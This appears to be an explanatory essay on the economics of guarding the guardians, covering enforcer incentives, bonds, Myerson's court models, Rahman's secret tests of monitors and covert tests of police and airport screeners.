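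In a hypothetical example, two herders want the same pasture. A herder who claims it alone gains 10, a herder who yields gets nothing, and if both claim it, they fight and lose 5 each. In one equilibrium the first herder claims and the second yields, and in another the roles are reversed. If they don't know which to expect, they may each claim with probability two thirds and gain zero on average. An elder can end the conflict by awarding the pasture to whoever arrived first. The loser yields because he expects the winner to claim, so the elder needs no soldiers. A shared idea of justice could also settle who gets the pasture, without an elder.

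But the elder can only choose among equilibria. If he told both herders to claim the pasture, each would do better by yielding. An announcement could restore honesty between the two permit officials in the earlier example because mutual honesty is already an equilibrium there. No announcement will make an inspector honest if he earns more by taking bribes, whatever anyone else does. Laboratory experiments have since tested how far announcements move people from one equilibrium to another.

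Mailath and colleagues define authority as the ability to influence what others do by what one says. For example, an elderly Mafia don can have authority over a flunky who would rather not commit murder. The don is too frail to hurt the flunky, who obeys because he expects other members to kill him if he refuses. Those members fear one another in turn. Where people mainly want to act alike, almost any person or group could hold authority in some equilibrium, so the theory is better at explaining why authority lasts than who gets it.

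The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin defined a sovereign as someone whom others habitually obey and who habitually obeys nobody else. Basu objects that Austin never properly explained why people obey. If they obey because of what they expect of each other, a bad ruler can benefit as easily as a good one. In *Conventions, Morals and Strategy*, Basu (2021) therefore wants societies to adopt conventions in advance that limit a leader's power.

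### Citizens who stop cooperating

Basu's enforcer has no reason to fine anyone after an offence. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, give him one by making him depend on the people he polices. In each period of their model, every producer chooses an effort *x*, which lowers his own payoff by *x* and gives each of the others, including the enforcer, a benefit *f*(*x*). The enforcer can then exert effort *y* to punish a producer, who loses *g*(*y*). Punishing brings the enforcer no immediate gain, so he would not do it without some later reward.

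Under the arrangement that Acemoglu and Wolitzky call one-time enforcer punishment, the enforcer punishes a shirker once and everyone returns to work in the next period. If he fails to punish, all the producers stop contributing for good. With *k* producers, and a weight δ that players give to the next period relative to the present one, the highest effort *x*\* and punishment *y*\* that this arrangement can sustain satisfy

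*x*\* = *g*(*y*\*) and *y*\* = [δ/(1 − δ)] · *k* · *f*(*x*\*).

In the left-hand equation, the punishment is just large enough to cancel what a producer saves by shirking. In the right-hand equation, what the enforcer loses by punishing equals the value to the enforcer of all the producers' future contributions.

Suppose a village has thirteen people, with *f*(*x*) = √*x*, *g*(*y*) = *y* and δ = 1/4. If all thirteen produce, and their only threat is to stop contributing after someone shirks, they can sustain an effort of 9 each. If one of them becomes the enforcer, the other twelve can sustain 16 each. The village's total payoff per period rises from 351 to 384, even with one fewer producer. Nobody shirks in this equilibrium, so the enforcer never punishes anyone.

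Threatening a shirker with both the enforcer's punishment and a halt in the villagers' contributions can deter him less than threatening punishment alone. Everyone benefits from the contributions, so the villagers cannot withhold them from the shirker without also withholding them from the enforcer. Suppose future cooperation is worth 100 to the enforcer, so he will give up as much as 100 to preserve it, and each unit he gives up to punish takes 2 from the shirker. The shirker then stands to lose 200. If the villagers also stop contributing for one season after every offence, the shirker and the enforcer each lose 30. Future cooperation is then worth only 70 to the enforcer, so he will give up at most 70 to punish. The shirker loses 140 from the punishment and 30 from the lost season, for a total of 170 instead of 200.

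The calculation changes if each unit of the enforcer's effort reduces the offender's payoff by only 0.5. The lost season then raises the offender's total loss from 50 to 65. In the small-group model, Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that enforcers should do all the punishment of ordinary offenders if an extra unit of their effort always reduces the offender's payoff by at least one unit. With weaker enforcers, the best arrangement adds a period in which the offender works while the others contribute less or nothing.

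Saving withdrawal only for when an enforcer fails to punish also protects a community from accidents. If any offence triggers a collapse, a single mistake can cause one. When enforcers punish offences, a collapse requires a producer to shirk by mistake and the enforcer to miss it. If each happens 1% of the time, the two coincide about once in 10,000 periods.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky extend the model to a hierarchy in which each level of enforcers punishes the level below. The citizens discipline the top level by ceasing to cooperate, which ends the regress of guardians. If a policeman fails to do his job, his superiors can punish him, so cooperation collapses only if every level above him fails as well. The same threat can deter enforcers from robbing citizens, as long as people can see robbery as easily as a failure to punish.

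The threat is less convincing if the enforcer expects forgiveness. A permanent collapse hurts the villagers too, and after a failure they would all be better off if they went back to work. In a variant where enforcers can also punish each other, the producers stop working for only one period, so carrying out the threat hurts them less. In the basic model, everyone sees everything. When news has to travel from person to person, the collapse spreads more slowly, because people must learn both that a producer shirked and that the enforcer did not punish the producer. Meanwhile, the negligent enforcer still benefits from the contributions of everyone who has not yet heard.

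### Cheap contributions and strong incentives

Few citizens follow an enforcer's work closely, so it matters how little attention might be enough to make the enforcer act. In an essay reposted by Labaree as *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians*, the researcher Julien Lie-Panis describes a model he built with colleagues. People in a large community repeatedly decide whether to trust one another, and those who receive trust decide whether to honour it. Others observe only some of these decisions, so cheats often keep a good reputation. People can also contribute to an institution that watches for cheating and punishes it. This works if contributions are easy and visible enough for reputation alone to sustain them, and if the institution turns them into incentives strong enough to stop the cheating.

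Suppose that a villager's good name is worth 10 to him and that he can steal timber worth 4 from the common forest. If his neighbours would notice the theft only 10% of the time, he expects to lose 1, so he takes the timber. Now suppose the village asks each household to pay 1 towards a forest guard, and neighbours notice 80% of those who do not pay. A household that refuses expects to lose 8, so it pays. If the guard raises the chance of catching a thief to 50%, the villager expects to lose 5 by stealing, which is more than the timber is worth, so he leaves it. Concern for reputation can therefore protect the forest by getting households to fund a guard, even when it is too weak to prevent theft directly.

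Lie-Panis gives the example of Japanese villages in the Tokugawa era, which hired mounted "detectives" to patrol their shared forests. The detectives could demand cash and sake from violators, and the village could impose heavier penalties, up to banishment. Villagers could not watch dozens of households in a large forest, but they could judge a few detectives. He describes modern aviation as a longer chain of the same kind, running from mechanics through supervisors, airline safety departments and national authorities to elected officials, with fewer and more visible people at each level.

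Lie-Panis's argument is strongest for laziness, since villagers notice when nobody patrols. It is weaker for collusion, because a detective who rides out every day and sells permission to cut timber looks diligent, and both he and the buyer want to keep the deal secret. The model also works only if people are patient enough to value future trust above an immediate gain. Lie-Panis accepts that institutions can only amplify cooperation that already exists. He cites the political scientist Robert Putnam's study of Italy, where regional governments created in 1970 with identical powers worked well in much of the north and badly in the south.

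### Laws that lose their informers

Enforcers also need citizens to report violations that officials miss. In *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson 2014), people choose how far to go in some harmful behaviour, such as tax evasion, and then meet a random partner. A law sets an upper limit on the behaviour. The government detects some violations itself and otherwise relies on the partner to report them. A law-abiding partner has a reason to report, because the violation harms everyone and he is worse off dealing with someone who behaves very differently from him. But a partner who is also breaking the law keeps quiet, since an investigation would expose him too.

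In a simplified version with invented numbers, cheating gains a business 50, the fine is 100, and the authorities detect 10% of cheats without help. If 80% of businesses obey the law, a cheat has an 82% chance of being fined, so the expected fine of 82 exceeds the gain. If only 30% obey, the chance falls to 37% and cheating is profitable. The tipping point is at about 44% obedience, and the authorities may be equally diligent on both sides of it.

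Acemoglu and Jackson's full model also has several equilibria when the fine is moderate, and only a sufficiently large fine makes universal obedience the only equilibrium. A slightly higher fine reduces the number of offenders, but the remaining offenders behave more extremely because they now expect more extreme partners. If the harm to others is small, a stricter law increases the number of offenders. In their dynamic version, where each generation responds to the behaviour of the last, tightening a law gradually works better, since a sudden ban on common behaviour immediately stops most potential informers from reporting others.

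Acemoglu and Jackson illustrate the point with duelling, which Louis XIII outlawed in France in 1626. They cite a historian's report of 10,000 duels among French officers, with more than 4,000 deaths, in the last thirty years of Louis XIV's reign. The authorities saw few duels themselves and relied on reports from participants and witnesses, most of whom accepted the custom. They also compare Greece, where an estimated 30% of taxes went unpaid in 2011, with the United Kingdom, where the figure was 7%. Norms may explain part of that gap, but so may differences in the kinds of business common in each country.

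Once most inspectors take bribes, they keep quiet about each other because reporting a colleague could expose their own guilt, just as Juvenal's guards kept quiet about the wife they were hired to watch. Laws that turn ordinary citizens into offenders also discourage reporting. A restaurant owner with an unlicensed kitchen will hesitate to report the inspector who extorts money from him.

### What withdrawal requires

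Citizens can discipline an enforcer by withdrawing cooperation only if they can see his failures, agree on what counts as a failure, and withhold something he needs. Diners who cannot tell that a fire certificate was bought will not react to it. Publishing inspection results would help if independent people could check them, but not if the corrupt inspector writes them himself.

Agreement about whether an enforcer has failed matters because a citizen who stops cooperating alone usually hurts himself more than the enforcer. He will stop only if he expects others to judge the enforcer's conduct as he does. A clear written law helps even if it changes no penalty, because a standard such as "no certificate without working sprinklers" gives everyone the same test of whether an inspector has done his job. A standard such as "reasonable precautions" would leave them arguing while the inspector kept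 his job. Where the public approves of the failure, as many white juries did after lynchings, making it more visible does not lead people to stop cooperating.

Finally, the enforcer has to depend on the people who withdraw. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's enforcers share in the village's output, directly or through a tax. The station managers in Kinshasa lived largely on bribes, and drivers who already knew about the bribes had no comparable way to cut off the managers' income. Likewise, a government funded by oil exports can ignore a fall in its citizens' work that would ruin one funded by income tax. An enforcer who depends on people is also vulnerable to them whether or not he has failed in his duty, as OpenAI's directors discovered in 2023 when most of the company's staff threatened to leave.

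## Theory: paying enforcers to stay honest, and who judges them

Citizens see too little of most officials' work to discipline them by withdrawing cooperation. An employer can instead make a post so valuable that the official will not risk losing it. The economists Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, asked how valuable it has to be. Suppose a fire inspector can gain $100,000 by abusing his power, and his employer would discover the abuse with probability 0.2. If he would then lose a reward worth R, his expected loss is 0.2 × R. He stays honest if that is at least $100,000, so R must be at least $500,000. In general,

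reward at risk ≥ gain from abuse ÷ chance of detection.

The enforcer's reward for staying honest is everything he would lose if dismissed, including his pension and any future pay above what he could earn elsewhere. An extra $25,000 a year above the market rate adds up to $500,000 over twenty years, ignoring interest.

Myerson states the rule in this form. Olken (2017) derives a lower figure in *Corruption Lecture* because he assumes that an official who is caught also loses the bribe. The inspector then keeps the $100,000 only 80% of the time, so abuse is worth $80,000 to him on average, and a reward of $400,000 is enough.

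As in Acemoglu and Jackson's model of informers, the chance of detection can depend on how many others are honest. In one of Olken's examples, it equals the share of honest officials. Under his version of the rule, a reward of $25,000 is then enough to deter the inspector if 80% of his colleagues are honest, but $400,000 is needed if only 20% are. A temporary pay rise or crackdown can therefore have a lasting effect if it makes enough officials honest to keep the chance of detection high afterwards.

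Olken also describes a test by Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky, who compared the prices that purchasing officers at Buenos Aires hospitals paid for identical supplies during a crackdown on corruption that began in 1996. Prices fell by 14.6% in the first nine months, when monitoring was most intense. Over the next seven months, when monitoring slackened, they were 9.7% below their original level. In that later period, prices fell more where officers earned more relative to what they could earn elsewhere. Pay that was 10% higher was associated with prices about 2.5% lower. Under intense monitoring, the effect of pay was too small to distinguish from chance. This fits the theory, since officers who are very likely to be caught need little extra pay to stay honest. But salaries were not assigned at random, and better-paid officers may have responded differently for other reasons.

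The reward that an official risks losing can itself come from corruption. Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied an Indian public employment programme in which officials stole by putting fake workers on the payroll. When theft from one type of project became more lucrative, officials stole less from another type. Olken presents this as evidence that officials behave better to keep a post in which they can steal later.

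### The bond and the judge

High salaries are expensive, so Becker and Stigler proposed that officials finance their own incentives. The inspector would post a $500,000 bond on appointment and get it back on retirement unless someone had found evidence of misconduct. A bond also deters abuse at the end of a career, when an official might otherwise have only a month of extra salary to lose.

In principle, a larger bond can replace most of the auditing. If the chance of detection fell from 0.2 to 0.01, a bond of $10 million would deter the same abuse with a twentieth of the audits. But few inspectors could raise that much, and Olken adds that high entry fees would encourage the state to fire people without cause, so the state should not cut audits that far.

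Myerson considers this temptation the basic flaw in the scheme. The leader who judges the inspector also gains from a guilty verdict. If he convicts an honest inspector, he keeps the $500,000 and can sell the vacant post to someone else. When the leader is the head of a sovereign state, the inspector has no higher court to appeal to.

False convictions also weaken the incentive to be honest. Suppose corrupt officials lose their bonds 20% of the time and honest ones lose them 10% of the time. Honesty then reduces the risk of losing the bond by only 10 percentage points, and the bond has to double to $1 million. If the leader convicts honest and corrupt officials equally often, no bond is large enough.

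Pensions that officials forfeit for misconduct are a modern version of the bond. Johnsen and Marcus (2020), in *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct*, apply the theory to state and local police in the United States. They also observe that public pension systems are badly underfunded. A government short of pension money saves some whenever it finds grounds to cancel a pension, so the officials who balance its budget should not also rule on misconduct.

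The criminologist William Black attacks Myerson for suggesting that candidates would pay for well-rewarded offices. Black argues that selling offices brings institutions into contempt and creates endemic corruption, and notes that it is typically a felony in the United States. Myerson himself explains how the scheme can fail, but the formula understates Black's objection. If candidates differ in how well they can hide bribes, the one who hides them best expects to earn the most from the post and will bid the most for it.

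Becker and Stigler also advocated private law enforcement, a proposal Landes and Posner took up in *The Private Enforcement of Law*. An enforcer who can keep a $10,000 fine has no reason to let an offender off for a $4,000 bribe. But he would also profit from accusing innocent people, so an honest judge is still necessary.

### A governor who can rebel

Myerson (2015), in *Moral Hazard in High Office and the Dynamics of Aristocracy*, analyses a ruler whose governors can take bribes or, worse, turn against him. The formulas below come from Myerson's earlier lecture on institutions, and the numbers are invented.

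A governor runs a distant province for a leader. She can govern well, take hidden gains worth 1 a year, or rebel openly, which is worth 5 to her. The leader can see a rebellion but not the hidden gains. He also sees crises, such as riots, which occur on average 0.1 times a year if she governs well and 0.6 times a year if she takes the hidden gains. A crisis is noisy evidence of corruption, because even an honest governor has one every ten years on average.

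To deter corruption, the leader has to make crises costly for the governor. Corruption brings her 1 a year and causes 0.5 extra crises a year, so each crisis must cost her 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. In Myerson's notation, where γ is the hidden gain and α and β are the crisis rates under good and corrupt government, the expected penalty is

τ = γ/(β − α).

The lower rate is subtracted because honest governors pay the penalty too. False convictions raised the required bond for the same reason.

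The leader pays his governors mostly in promises. A governor's *credit*, as Myerson calls it, is the present value of everything she can expect from the leader. A crisis reduces it by 2. She learns of a crisis shortly before the leader does, so she has time to rebel, and will if she expects less than 5 from staying loyal. Her credit before any crisis must therefore be at least 5 + 2 = 7.

Suppose a governor with a credit of 8 has a crisis. The leader cannot simply reduce her credit to 6, because at the next crisis it would be about to fall to 4, and she would rebel to get 5 instead. He cannot reduce it by only 1, because that would be too little to deter corruption. He cannot announce that he will dismiss her, because she would rather rebel than lose everything.

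Myerson's solution is to leave the decision partly to chance. The leader summons the governor to his court, where she can't rebel. With probability 6/7, she keeps her post with a credit of 7. With probability 1/7, she loses it and gets nothing. On average she can expect 6, which is 2 less than before the crisis but more than the 5 she could get by rebelling, so she answers the summons. The leader follows the same procedure whenever a governor with a credit U below 9 has a crisis, and she keeps her post with probability (U − 2)/7. If her credit is 9 or more, the leader can subtract 2 without bringing it below 7, so he doesn't need to dismiss her.

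Under this plan no governor gains by being corrupt, so every crisis is bad luck and every governor who loses her post is innocent. The leader still has to punish governors for crises, because if he always forgave them, they would start taking the hidden gains from corruption.

But the leader also has a reason to punish too often. He owes 7 to the governor if he reinstates her and 7 to her successor if he replaces her, but a successor will also pay him her entire wealth of 3 for the post. He therefore gains 3 by dismissing the governor even when the draw favours her. If governors expect him to do this every time, a summons to court is worth nothing to them, and they rebel at the first crisis.

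### Why the leader needs a court

Someone therefore has to check that the leader keeps to the agreed odds. Other governors cannot tell from a single dismissal, because a fair procedure would also dismiss the governor one time in seven. Three dismissals in three such trials would be suspicious, since fair odds would produce them only one time in 343. But by then the leader could have cheated three governors, so the others need to watch the procedure itself.

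Myerson argues that this is why rulers throughout history have gathered their high officials in courts and councils. The governors would stop trusting a leader who cheated one of them in front of the rest, and each would then do better by stealing or rebelling. Suppose the leader has ten governors, gains 3 by cheating one of them, and loses 2 for each governor who stops trusting him. If only the victim knows, the leader loses 2 and comes out ahead, but if all ten know, he loses 20.

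The court also completes Hurwicz's circle of guards. The leader monitors each governor, and the governors together monitor the leader's judgments, so they need no higher guardian. *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024) therefore compares a state's central leadership to a community that specialises in maintaining trust within the group.

It matters what the court can do to a leader who cheats. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) models an island that yields its ruler 90 a year. A challenger arrives every five years on average, and the ruler needs captains to fight for him. Each battle costs a captain 5. In the main example, both sides have thirty captains and an even chance of winning, and future income is discounted at 5% a year. A captain will fight only if the ruler promises him at least 2.5 a year, so thirty captains cost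 75 and leave the ruler 15.

Once he has won, the ruler would like to stop paying. Keeping his promises is worth 100 to him in total, counting the chance that he loses a future battle, but if he pays nobody and keeps the whole 90 until the next challenger arrives, he can expect 360. The members of a "weak court" can share complaints and refuse to fight next time but cannot depose him, so they can't stop him from cheating. A "strong court" can depose him at once, which reduces the value of cheating to zero, so he pays.

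The captains also need a reason to complain honestly. In this example, continued service is worth 10 to a captain between battles, and he would lose it if the court turned against the ruler without cause. A captain whom the ruler has cheated expects nothing more from him, so he loses nothing by complaining. His absence from court can be enough to alert the others.

Myerson concludes that the strong court benefits the ruler too. An absolute ruler, whose captains cannot communicate with each other, could not recruit anyone against a rival with thirty captains, because each recruit would expect him to cheat. A ruler with a weak court would have the same problem. Competition for power therefore favours leaders whose own supporters can remove them.

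This conclusion depends on a shared understanding of what counts as cheating. Captains who can depose a ruler for failing to pay 2.5 could also demand 3. Myerson assumes that the leader settles the terms with his captains before the first battle and that the captains later coordinate on those terms. If the captains instead insist on equal shares, an oligarchy replaces the leader. Every new member must then receive a full share, so the existing members keep the group small. In the numerical example, the group has 18 members instead of 30.

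### A privileged inner group

The governor model implies that the guardians at the top will be rich and hard to remove. Suppose governors trust the leader to owe them up to 20, and the interest rate is again 5%. A new governor starts with a credit of 7. Between crises, her credit grows by 5% a year plus 0.2, which compensates an honest governor for the crises she can expect. After a little more than three years without a crisis, her credit passes 9, and she can no longer lose the post because of a single crisis. After almost sixteen years without one, her credit reaches 20, and the leader starts paying her in cash for the first time, at 1.2 a year. It would then take seven crises in quick succession to bring her to trial, while an honest governor averages one every ten years.

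Delaying payment is cheapest for the leader. If he paid the governor in cash earlier, her credit would stay low and crises would lead to more dismissals. But delay eventually leaves him owing large sums to officials he can hardly ever dismiss, whom Myerson describes as an "entrenched aristocracy". When corruption costs the leader little, it can even be efficient for him to forgive the losses of governors with low credit.

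Voters face a similar problem when they cannot fully observe politicians' work. *Political Accountability Under Moral Hazard* (2023) models how they can use re-election as a reward. In the model, the best scheme gives politicians more security after good performance, so first-term politicians are among the hardest-working and the most likely to lose office. Effort tends to decline as politicians become more secure.

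Wealthy candidates reduce the cost of these rewards because they can pay more for the post. In a related model in his lecture, Myerson shows that a state can avoid paying any extra reward by choosing a manager with enough money of his own to forfeit if a project fails. An egalitarian state has no such candidates, so it has to make some people rich, force people to accept posts that carry a risk of punishment, or give up some efficiency. Myerson cites the sociologist Robert Michels, who observed in 1915 that even the leaders of socialist parties formed a privileged elite.

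Myerson also argues that a constitution is incomplete without the people who first hold office under it, because they expect to benefit from it and so have a reason to defend it. He considers the identity of the American founders as essential to their constitution as its text. This group of officeholders must be small enough to hear a case against any member, and each member must be confident that the others would react if the leader cheated him. Myerson thinks this helps explain why families, school friends and a leader's personal followers have so often controlled governments, even when those ties had nothing to do with policy.

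Members of such a group are loyal to the arrangement that pays them, so they will uphold a constitution if it pays them to. But an inspector with $500,000 to lose will also hesitate to report a superior or refuse an illegal order. The prospect of losing the reward deters whatever the people who control it choose to punish, and they may choose to punish honesty.

The court protects its members from the leader but does not protect outsiders. In Myerson's *Local agency costs of political centralization* (2021), an autocrat may prefer to keep an official who diverts money from public services, as long as the official shares it with him. The traffic police managers in Kinshasa had a similar arrangement with their street officers. Myerson's autocrat values better services only when poor ones lead residents to cut the investments he taxes. Myerson concludes that local government will serve residents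 only if the residents have some power of their own to punish.

### Leaders who can do without their officials

All this depends on the leader needing the people who judge him. Myerson derives a limit on what a ruler with a weak court can credibly promise his captains. If the ruler wins half his battles and challengers arrive every five years on average, the limit is 40% of his revenue. If challengers arrive once a century, it falls to about 8%, because he can break his promises and expect to enjoy the proceeds for a long time.

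A leader may also decide that capable officials are too dangerous to have. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes a model in which a dictator first chooses whether to recruit a powerful deputy, knowing that the deputy may try to replace him. An incompetent dictator may prefer no deputy, because he does not trust himself to win a contest for power. Gehlbach calls this the "Idi Amin Principle", after the Ugandan ruler who had no regular right-hand man during his eight years in power. Such a leader has a weaker government, but he is safer and no deputy can call him to account.

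The officials must also be able to see how the leader treats their colleagues. He can keep the court and still avoid their scrutiny by removing people in private, meeting each official separately, or controlling the record of the trial. Even an honest trial is hard to follow when the evidence is technical or secret, whereas the officials in the governor model know the correct odds and can watch the draw.

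A leader has the strongest reason to accept these limits before he wins power, while he still has to recruit supporters. Once the thirty captains have won the battle, their ruler would prefer to keep only about 23 of them until the next challenger arrives. Supporters who want a court therefore have to secure it before the victory. Even then, the court will restrain him only while they remain hard to replace with rival officials, foreign troops or AI systems.

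## Theory: testing a monitor with questions whose answers are known

Becker and Stigler's reward for honesty deters an inspector only if somebody looks for his abuses. Their formula takes the chance of detection as given, so it depends on an auditor who examines the files. If the auditor can earn the same salary by reporting that all is well without examining them, the chance of detection is zero and no reward is large enough to deter the inspector.

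Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, looks for a contract that would make a monitor do his job. The *American Economic Review* published the final version in 2012. In the opening example, Ann owns a restaurant and is too busy to count the money in the till, so she hires Bob to count it every night and compare it with the bills. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to lie, but also no reason to count the money. If she pays him only when he reports a mismatch, he will report one every night without opening the till, and if she pays him only when he reports no mismatch, he will report none.

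Ann can solve the problem by sometimes secretly taking money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to find out which answer will earn his wage.

On nights when a waiter steals from the till, Ann has taken nothing, so Bob loses his wage if he honestly reports the mismatch. He will still report it if he thinks Ann is more likely to have caused it. If thefts became more common than tests, he would do better to deny the mismatch, unless Ann paid him more for finding mismatches she had caused.

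### A worker and his monitor

In the formal version, an owner employs a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. Friday and Robinson each gain 1 by being idle. Robinson learns whether Friday worked only if he monitors, but he can report whatever he likes either way. The owner cannot have Friday work all the time, because Robinson would then know what to report without monitoring. He would stop monitoring, and Friday would stop working.

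She therefore gives each man an instruction that she keeps secret from the other. Suppose there is a 90% chance that she tells Friday to work and a 10% chance that she tells him to be idle. Independently, there is a 10% chance that she tells Robinson to monitor and a 90% chance that she tells him to rest. She makes these payments only when she has told Robinson to monitor, and pays nobody when she has told him to rest.

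| | She told Friday to work | She told Friday to be idle |
|---|---|---|
| Robinson reports work | Robinson 1.11, Friday 10 | nothing |
| Robinson reports idleness | nothing | Robinson 10, Friday nothing |

Each of Robinson's payments is 1 divided by the probability of the corresponding instruction to Friday, so 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 and 1/0.1 = 10. Friday's payment is 1 divided by the probability that Robinson is monitoring.

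If Robinson monitors and tells the truth, he expects 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. If he rests and reports work, he gains 1 from resting and expects another 0.9 × 1.11 = 1, for a total of 2. Resting and reporting idleness also gives him 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. He is indifferent among the three options, so the owner doubles all the payments. Monitoring is then worth 4 to him and resting 3. When the owner tells Friday to work, Friday now expects 0.1 × 20 = 2 from working and 1 from being idle, so he works.

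With doubled payments, the owner pays Robinson 0.4 and Friday 1.8 per period on average. She also loses Friday's work one time in ten. Rahman suggests that she could avoid this loss by testing Robinson with something harmless, such as telling Friday to change the colour of his socks. In the model, Robinson sees everything or nothing, but a real monitor might glance at the socks and ignore the work. A test therefore has to require as much effort as monitoring the work.

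The question in the paper's title comes from the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who proposed in 1972 that the monitor should own the firm and keep whatever remains after paying the workers. Rahman objects that a monitor who pays Friday out of his own pocket gains by claiming that Friday was idle. Myerson's ruler had the same reason to convict honest governors. Under the secret instructions, Robinson is an employee who does equally well with either verdict, as long as it is correct.

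### How the regress ends

Rahman's main theorem gives the condition under which an owner can bring people's behaviour as close as she likes to a given plan, whatever their preferences. The condition is that every departure from the plan must change the probability of some report in at least one situation. That situation need not be part of the plan, and the owner may create it very rarely. In the example, the plan is for Friday to work and Robinson to rest, and the owner approaches it by asking Robinson to monitor, and Friday to be idle, less and less often.

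The payments depend on her secret instructions, so different instructions can expose different ways of cheating, and she does not need one test that catches them all. If Robinson always reports work, he is wrong when she has told Friday to be idle, and if he always reports idleness, he is wrong when she has told Friday to work.

The theorem ends the regress of guardians because it does not require her to detect every departure from monitoring. Suppose a fire department wants an inspector to open every sprinkler valve, but he reads a pressure gauge instead. If the gauge would miss a fault in some building, the department can create that fault in a test building and withhold his pay when he overlooks it. If the gauge would reveal the same faults as opening the valves in every possible building, he is still inspecting the sprinklers, and the department has no reason to object to his using it.

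He may then find an even easier shortcut, but the same argument applies to it. Since he has a finite number of methods, he must eventually reach one from which any further profitable shortcut would change his reports. The department can deter such shortcuts with a test, so it does not need another inspector to watch him.

The condition fails if a worker can do something useless that looks like work. In one of Rahman's examples, Friday can also play solitaire, which he likes at least as much as working and which Robinson cannot distinguish from working, so no payment will make him work. Similarly, if a contractor can install dummy sprinklers that pass every available inspection, paying the inspector to be diligent will not protect the building.

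### Money, secrecy and promises

The closer the owner gets to her plan, the more she has to pay for rare events. If she tells Friday to be idle only 1% of the time and Robinson to monitor only 1% of the time, the payments of 10 become 100, even before she doubles them. Becker and Stigler's bond had the same problem when audits became rare. If the owner can pay at most 10, both percentages have to be at least 10%. Rahman accepts that real payments have limits, and treats unlimited payments as a benchmark that shows which outcomes an owner can approach.

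It is harder to keep Friday's instruction secret. If Friday tells Robinson what it is, Robinson can report the right answer without monitoring. With doubled payments, Robinson then expects 5 instead of 4. When the owner has told Friday to work, Friday can be idle and expect 3 instead of 2. Rahman calls this a notable weakness of the contract. One reply is that Robinson need not believe Friday, so not sharing information remains an equilibrium. The owner can also adjust the payments so that Friday has no reason to tell Robinson the truth, but with only one worker she cannot stop Robinson from buying the information. Rahman claims that with a second worker, the owner can design payments that withstand such deals.

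The contract can fail even if the two men never speak. Suppose Friday is idle whatever the owner tells him. Watching him then reveals nothing about his instruction, so Robinson rests, always reports work and expects 3. Because Robinson always reports work, Friday loses nothing by being idle. This is also an equilibrium, so the contract fails Hurwicz's strong test. It passes Myerson's weak test because each man does best by obeying if the other obeys.

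The contract also depends on the owner's honesty. When Bob reports a mismatch, Ann can claim that she took nothing from the till and withhold his wage. He cannot prove that she is lying, and once he expects her to lie, he will stop counting. Rahman assumes that the contract binds Ann and that others can verify her instructions afterwards. She could leave each instruction in a sealed envelope with a lawyer, but then Bob would have to trust the lawyer.

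Rahman proposes solving this by adding a second worker, Saturday. The owner usually tells both men to work, but occasionally tells one, chosen at random, to be idle. If Robinson's report matches her instructions, he pays the workers who worked. If he is wrong about one worker, he pays a penalty to the other, and if he is wrong about both, he pays both a very large penalty. The payments always add up to zero, so the owner neither pays nor receives anything and cannot save a wage by lying. Rahman concludes that "nobody needs to monitor the principal".

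This removes one temptation, but the owner could still be tempted to sell Robinson the instructions. Robinson would pay up to 1 for them, because knowing them would save him the effort of monitoring. Somebody also has to make Robinson pay his penalties. Secret tests can replace a second layer of monitors, but the person who sets the tests is in the same position as Myerson's ruler, whose officials needed to see how he judged each case.

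### Covert tests of police and airport screeners

Rahman points out that organisations already use secret tests of this kind. Police investigators in New York and Oakland dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers would return them with all the money. Investigators also left cash in illegally parked cars to test tow-truck drivers, and set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would offer protection for a fee. In New York, honest officers joined corrupt groups as informants, and although there were only a few of them, nobody could be certain which colleagues would keep quiet.

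Such tests are well suited to bribery, which leaves no victim with a reason to complain. The chance of being caught taking a bribe equals the share of offers that are fake. If one in ten of the owners who offer the sprinkler inspector $4,000 is an undercover investigator, Olken's version of Becker and Stigler's rule requires a reward of $36,000 to keep him honest. If real offers became ten times as common, investigators would have to make about ten times as many fake ones for the same reward to be enough.

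The U.S. Transportation Security Administration (TSA) projects images of bombs onto screeners' X-ray displays and sends testers through checkpoints with hidden weapons. ABC News reported in 2015 that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests by undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security. In one, a screener patted down a tester and missed a fake explosive taped to his back. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, reported that screeners still failed more than half the time in a later round.

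These figures do not refute Rahman's argument. Robinson always discovers the truth if he looks, but an attentive screener can miss a weapon because the equipment or procedure is bad. The contract also requires the screener's pay or career to depend on the result, and a test that only measures performance doesn't give him that incentive.

Who runs the tests also matters. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some airports had not reported their test results as TSA policy required. TSA itself had concluded that the pass rates from one of its undercover testing programmes were unreliable. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that such tests should be independent of the organisation they examine. An agency that publicises its pass rate has a reason to set easy tests, and it may do little about the failures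 it finds. In 2019, GAO's *Aviation Security* reported that TSA had no deadlines for its process of addressing weaknesses found in undercover tests.

### Monitors who fear the accused

Unlike Bob, who has nothing to fear from a thief, a clerk who reports her superior may lose her career. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, study a monitor in her position. The *Review of Economic Studies* published a later version in 2019 as *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*. In the model, the clerk sees without effort or expense whether an official is corrupt, and sends the authorities either an accusation or an all-clear. The official cannot see her message, but he can see whether they investigate him, and he can threaten in advance to punish her if they do.

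If the authorities investigate every accusation and nothing else, an investigation proves that the clerk accused him. He threatens her with something terrible, she sends an all-clear, and nobody investigates. He never has to carry out the threat, so he loses nothing by making it.

The authorities can protect her by sometimes investigating officials whom nobody has accused. An investigation then no longer proves that she spoke, and the official must sometimes carry out his threat even though she kept quiet. To punish her, he may have to spend money, use up favours or risk exposure.

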